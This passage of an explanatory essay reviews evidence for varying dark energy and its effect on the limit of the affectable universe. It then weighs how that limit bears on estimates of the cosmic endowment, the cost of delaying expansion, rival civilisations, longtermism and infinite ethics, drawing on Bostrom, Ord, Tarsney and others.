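The strongest result depended on the supernovae that are hardest to compare. Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?*, found that the preference disappeared when they left out the nearby supernovae in the Dark Energy Survey sample, which came from older surveys. Recalibrating the whole sample then reduced the preference from 4.2σ to 3.2σ, and the different samples now agree better. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merged Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey sample, analysed all 2,884 supernovae in the same way, and found a preference of 3.3σ.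 Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, allowed for surveys having misjudged their errors or shared some of them, and the preference remained.

Supernovae can't fully explain the evidence for varying dark energy, because DESI and the microwave background give 3.1σ without them. That result depends on the optical depth, which measures how much of the microwave background's light scattered off free electrons on its way here. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) assumed a higher optical depth than the standard analysis, and found no evidence for varying dark energy from those two sources and less than 2σ after adding supernovae. Lahav and Shah say the optical depth would have to be above about 0.07 to reconcile ΛCDM with the data. Analyses of Planck satellite data give 0.052 to 0.063. Estimates that leave out Planck's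 large-scale polarisation data give about 0.078, but with a large uncertainty.

Some astronomers go much further. They argue that a supernova's brightness depends on the age of the star that exploded, and that after correcting for this, the data show that the universe's expansion is no longer accelerating. If so, the affectable universe might have no edge. Lahav and Shah say that a detailed analysis of the data does not support such a large effect, and Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the evidence for acceleration still holds.

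In late 2026, the evidence for varying dark energy was mostly a little above 3σ. Lahav and Shah equate 3.2σ with odds of about 5 to 1 in its favour, which they consider interesting but not conclusive. These odds depend on the method. Alam, using Pantheon+ and a test that penalises extra parameters, found that the data mildly favoured ΛCDM.

Experts remain divided. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* that it seems "implausible" that future surveys will rescue ΛCDM. Schilling quotes the cosmologist George Efstathiou, who is more confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong than the team is that its result is no fluke.

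### From the past to the infinite future

Most of these studies describe varying dark energy with the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here w₀ is the value of w today and wₐ sets how quickly w changes. The fit with the recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae gives w₀ = −0.80 and wₐ = −0.72, so w was below −1 in the past and has been rising since. If we extend the formula into the future, w passes −1/3 when cosmic distances are about 1.65 times what they are now, and it keeps rising. The acceleration ends, dark energy eventually thins out faster than matter, and the limit disappears. Light leaving today would pass 16.5 billion light years in roughly 30 billion years and keep going. With similar values, Lahav and Shah find that matter dominates again about 6 billion years from now.

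But this formula is just the simplest approximation around the present, a straight line in a, and nobody chose it for what it implies about the future. The observations cover only values of a up to 1, while the limit depends on what happens as a goes to infinity. A straight line with any nonzero slope eventually gives implausibly large values of w.

Other formulas fit the same past and lead somewhere else. dos Santos, Morais and colleagues (2025), in *A New Window on Dynamical Dark Energy*, also use one that avoids this runaway growth:

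w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a) / (a² + (1 − a)²)

As a grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and w approaches w₀, which is −0.86 in their version. That is well below −1/3, so there is still a limit to how far we can reach. With their values, the affectable radius is about 22 billion light years, whereas the usual formula gives no limit.

In Alam's paper, three formulas for varying dark energy match the observations almost equally well. In the far future, w grows without bound in the first, approaches 0 in the second and settles near −0.6 in the third. Only the third keeps a limit on what can be reached. Better surveys could establish that dark energy has varied until now, but deciding between these futures would take a physical theory of what dark energy is.

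## What the limit adds to estimates of the value of the future

Estimates of how much good the future could hold usually begin with the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use. The affectable universe sets an upper limit on this endowment. Converting the endowment into an amount of value takes several more assumptions, and some of them change the estimate far more than the exact location of the limit does.

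### From stars to lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Ord worked, made the best-known estimate in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines probes that build copies of themselves from material they find along the way. At 50 per cent of light speed they could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and at 99 per cent about 2 × 10²⁰. Both figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts for the same speeds if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars, so they probably assume coasting probes too. Bostrom describes them as close to the most our descendants could ever acquire. For the slower probes that is too low, since craft that kept up their speed could reach about seven times the volume. (He also equates the region within reach with the Hubble volume, the common mistake described earlier, but his star counts don't seem to depend on it.)

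He then supposes that one star in ten has a planet where people could live, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives per planet and about 10³⁵ in all. This total assumes the faster probes, and with the slower ones it would be about 6 × 10³³. Housing people inside rotating cylinders in space instead of on planets might raise it to 10⁴³.

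Bostrom gets a much larger total by considering emulations, which are detailed simulations of human brains run on computers. Solar collectors surrounding a star like the Sun would capture about 10²⁶ watts, enough for 10⁴⁷ operations per second on very efficient computers. One emulated person needs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁹ people at once. If stars shine for 10¹⁸ seconds, or about 30 billion years, the total across all reachable stars is 10⁸⁵ operations and 10⁵⁸ lives.

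| Step in the estimate | People on planets | Emulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars reached at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| People at one time, averaged per star | 10⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| Duration | 1 billion years | 30 billion years |
| Total lives of 100 years | about 10³⁵ | about 10⁵⁸ |

The two totals differ by 23 powers of ten, and nearly all of this comes from the number of people each star supports at one time.

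The limit on travel makes much less difference. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Even at the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only 5 to 500 times as many stars as Bostrom's faster probes, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many stars a galaxy has. The estimates are closer still when measured by energy. Ord estimates that all the starlight in the affectable universe has a power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Bostrom allows 10²⁶ watts for each of his 2 × 10²⁰ stars, which would give half of that. Varying dark energy would also change little unless it removed the limit, since a radius of 22 billion light years instead of 16.5 would multiply the number of stars by only 2.4.

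Assumptions about computers matter more than the number of reachable stars. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, twice Bostrom's figure, but only 10⁴² operations per second for each star, a hundred thousand times fewer than his.

### Computing when space is colder

The total could be far higher if computers ran later, at lower temperatures. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. The cosmic microwave background is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it will be about a trillionth as warm, so the same energy could erase a trillion times as many bits. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature would stop falling at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, because the event horizon gives off faint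 radiation that never cools. Waiting until then would multiply the possible computation by about 10³⁰, a larger increase than that from replacing biological lives with digital ones.

Reaching many galaxies would then add little to any single computation that needed results from all of them. Distant galaxies would have to send their results before expansion isolated them at about 150 billion years, when the background radiation will have cooled only to about a six-thousandth of its present temperature. Ord suggests that even a billion galaxies working until then might do no more computing than one galaxy could do at 500 billion years.

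He treats these figures as upper bounds, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold. He also cites a more basic objection, which the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson published in 2019. They argue that a computer doesn't have to heat its surroundings to erase bits. It can transfer the disorder to any system that is not yet fully disordered, and the universe has vast numbers of these. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of the system's remaining order at any temperature, so waiting gains nothing. If they are right, the factor of 10³⁰ disappears.

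### The cost of waiting

About three galaxies leave the affectable universe every year, which means thousands of stars every second. But this is only about one part in 5 billion of its volume, and it takes some 50 million years to lose 1 per cent. Ord gives approximate losses for a range of delays, and the last column applies his percentages to his unrounded count of 17.5 billion galaxies:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies lost |
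|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3.5 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 35 million |
| 100 million years | 2% | 350 million |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 3.5 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 14 billion |
| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% | all but the Local Group's 55 |

Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay is worth it if it improves a civilisation's chance of success, or the quality of what it achieves in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion. He gives the same threshold for the speed of its spacecraft, but the cube rule implies that a third of that improvement would be enough.

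Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003 by counting the lives lost to delay. A civilisation could support people with the energy of stars that now goes unused. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential digital lives, or at least 10 trillion biological ones. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years wastes less than 1 per cent of what they could provide. Bostrom therefore held that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

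On Ord's figures, the acceptable delay is longer, and it also depends on how likely success was to begin with. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent increases the expected total by 2 per cent, which makes up for the galaxies lost over about 100 million years of delay. Raising it from 10 to 11 per cent increases the expected total by 10 per cent, which makes up for more than 500 million years.

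A galaxy that leaves the affectable universe is lost for good, but a star that shines on empty space keeps almost all its mass, which later settlers may be able to use. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. If settlers could exploit this, the starlight lost before they arrived would hardly matter. Even if they relied on starlight, losing galaxies might be more serious than losing starlight, because a year's delay wastes only one part in 30 billion of the light from stars that shine steadily for 30 billion years.

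These arguments give weight to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people alive now, delay looks much worse. People alive today would gain little from a safer departure in 10 million years, but new technology in the next few decades might save their lives.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this view to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He assumes that such AI could stop people from ageing. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 if their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI now has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises their average remaining lifespan, compared with never launching it, when

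(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life the AI would add, and would be 33 per cent if people gained only 20 years. If people can wait while the technology becomes safer, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

The cosmic endowment plays no part in this calculation. In a post introducing the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal point of view, but left this for future work that "might never get done". He adds that finding the best timing overall would require considering factors he omitted.

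### Rival civilisations

Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilisations. In *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, an online discussion of that estimate, one commenter objects that humanity's share could be much smaller if Hanson is right about aliens. In 2021, Hanson and three colleagues argued that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. They explain this by supposing that other civilisations are spreading fast and will soon leave no room for new ones to arise. They estimate that each of these civilisations will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is less than 1/600 of Ord's 20 billion.

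Astronomers have seen no such civilisations, but this is weak evidence against fast ones. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already come halfway to us by the time its first light arrives, and one expanding at 99 per cent would be almost here. A patient civilisation could also hide by delaying visible projects in each galaxy until light from them could no longer reach anyone outside its territory.

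Even a 100,000-fold reduction would leave an enormous number of potential lives. But rivals also affect how much would be lost if humanity died out. If another civilisation would settle the same galaxies, the loss would depend on how much better or worse our civilisation would have been than theirs.

Competition also increases the loss from delay. Suppose that rivals on every side would meet us a billion light years from here, leaving us about 4 million galaxies. If everyone travels at almost the speed of light, each year we wait moves the frontier half a light year closer and shrinks our volume by 1.5 parts in a billion. That is about eight times the loss Ord calculates, though a small improvement in safety would still outweigh it.

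### How long our influence could last

A large future is a reason to act only if people today can predictably improve it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a mathematical model to test whether they can. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney imagines a donor who spends $1 million on reducing existential risk. Tarsney very cautiously assumes that this raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the model, survivors then spread through space at 10 per cent of the speed of light.

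The donor's influence may not last. Humanity could die out later anyway, or another civilisation could have replaced it if it had died out earlier. In either case, the donation no longer makes a difference. If r is the yearly rate of such events, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so the expected benefit at time t is roughly proportional to

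t³ e^(−rt)

This rises until t = 3/r and then falls towards zero. (The full model also allows for stars being much more densely packed in the Milky Way.) Tarsney finds that the donation does more good than spending the money on public health in poor countries if r is below about 0.000135, or one such event every 7,400 years.

If these events happen once every 100,000 years, nearly all the benefit comes within 1 to 2 million years. By then settlers would be no more than about 200,000 light years away, so the edge of the affectable universe would make no difference. Tarsney leaves cosmic expansion out of the model because it matters only over billions of years.

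The limit would matter a great deal if the donor's influence lasted forever. Without cosmic expansion, settlers could keep going until the last stars burned out in about 10¹⁴ years, when they would be 10 trillion light years away. Expansion would limit them to 1.65 billion light years. Adding this limit to the model would cut the total benefit by a factor of more than 50 billion.

Nobody knows what r is, so Tarsney also considers the possibility that it is very low. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle other stars, and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that r is at most one in a million. Those chances alone make the donation about 47 times as valuable as the health spending. But the case for longtermism may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people think should not decide what we do. Tarsney tentatively suggests being longtermist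 on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

### Whether more resources mean more value

Tarsney's model also assumes that value is proportional to resources, so that twice as many stars are worth twice as much. Suppose instead that value rises by the same amount each time a civilisation's power use grows tenfold. Ord estimates that humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, while the Milky Way's stars give off 4 × 10³⁷ watts, which is about 24.5 tenfold increases more. Using all the starlight in the affectable universe would take another nine, so nearly three quarters of the possible gain would be available without leaving our galaxy.

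Bostrom replied to this sort of objection in 2003. Some good things, such as diversity, may add less and less value as a population grows, but he argued that his conclusion holds as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up. This is a good answer to people who accept that some value keeps adding up, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that all value eventually levels off.

It is also hard to say what a digital life is worth. In the online discussion of Bostrom's estimate, one commenter points out that digital minds might be nearly immortal and easy to copy, or might form swarms in which individuals hardly matter. Counting them in human lives could then be misleading. The lives might also be bad, and reaching more galaxies would then multiply the harm.

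### An infinite universe

The whole universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many good and bad lives. Adding a finite number of good lives would then leave the total unchanged, so a theory that simply compares totals couldn't even say that saving a life makes the world better. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that we can avoid most of this problem if we can affect only a finite part of the universe. They compare outcomes one location at a time, where a location may be a person or a position in space and time, and then add up the differences:

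| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| Value in outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 each |
| Difference (A − B) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both outcomes have infinite total value, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. Nearly all the theories philosophers and economists have proposed for this problem agree with this rule. The rule lets us ignore every location our choice doesn't change.

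The event horizon alone can't guarantee a finite number of affected locations, because a finite region that lasted forever could still contain infinitely many lives. Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore rely on both the speed of light and the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left. If life ends at some date, light can cover only a finite distance before then, even in a universe whose expansion isn't accelerating.

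There are exceptions. After the heat death, random fluctuations might keep producing conscious brains forever. Our actions may affect which of these brains appear, but we can't know how, so Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that we can leave them out of our decisions. It is harder to ignore the possibility that our descendants will create new universes or perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. Helping humanity survive makes this slightly more likely, and so changes the prospects of infinitely many possible lives. If a theory can rank such options, this possibility strengthens the case for longtermism, because an infinite gain outweighs any finite one. But in some cases there may be no answer to which option is better.

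All these arguments also assume that our choices matter only through what they cause. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what we should expect to be true if we do it. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many people in situations almost exactly like ours, and our choosing well would be evidence that they do too. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that we could then have to consider infinitely many consequences of our choices, most of them far outside the affectable universe. Some commenters in the online discussion suggest that cooperating with distant beings who reason as we do could matter more than the size of the cosmic endowment. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that having evidence about what distant people do does not influence them.
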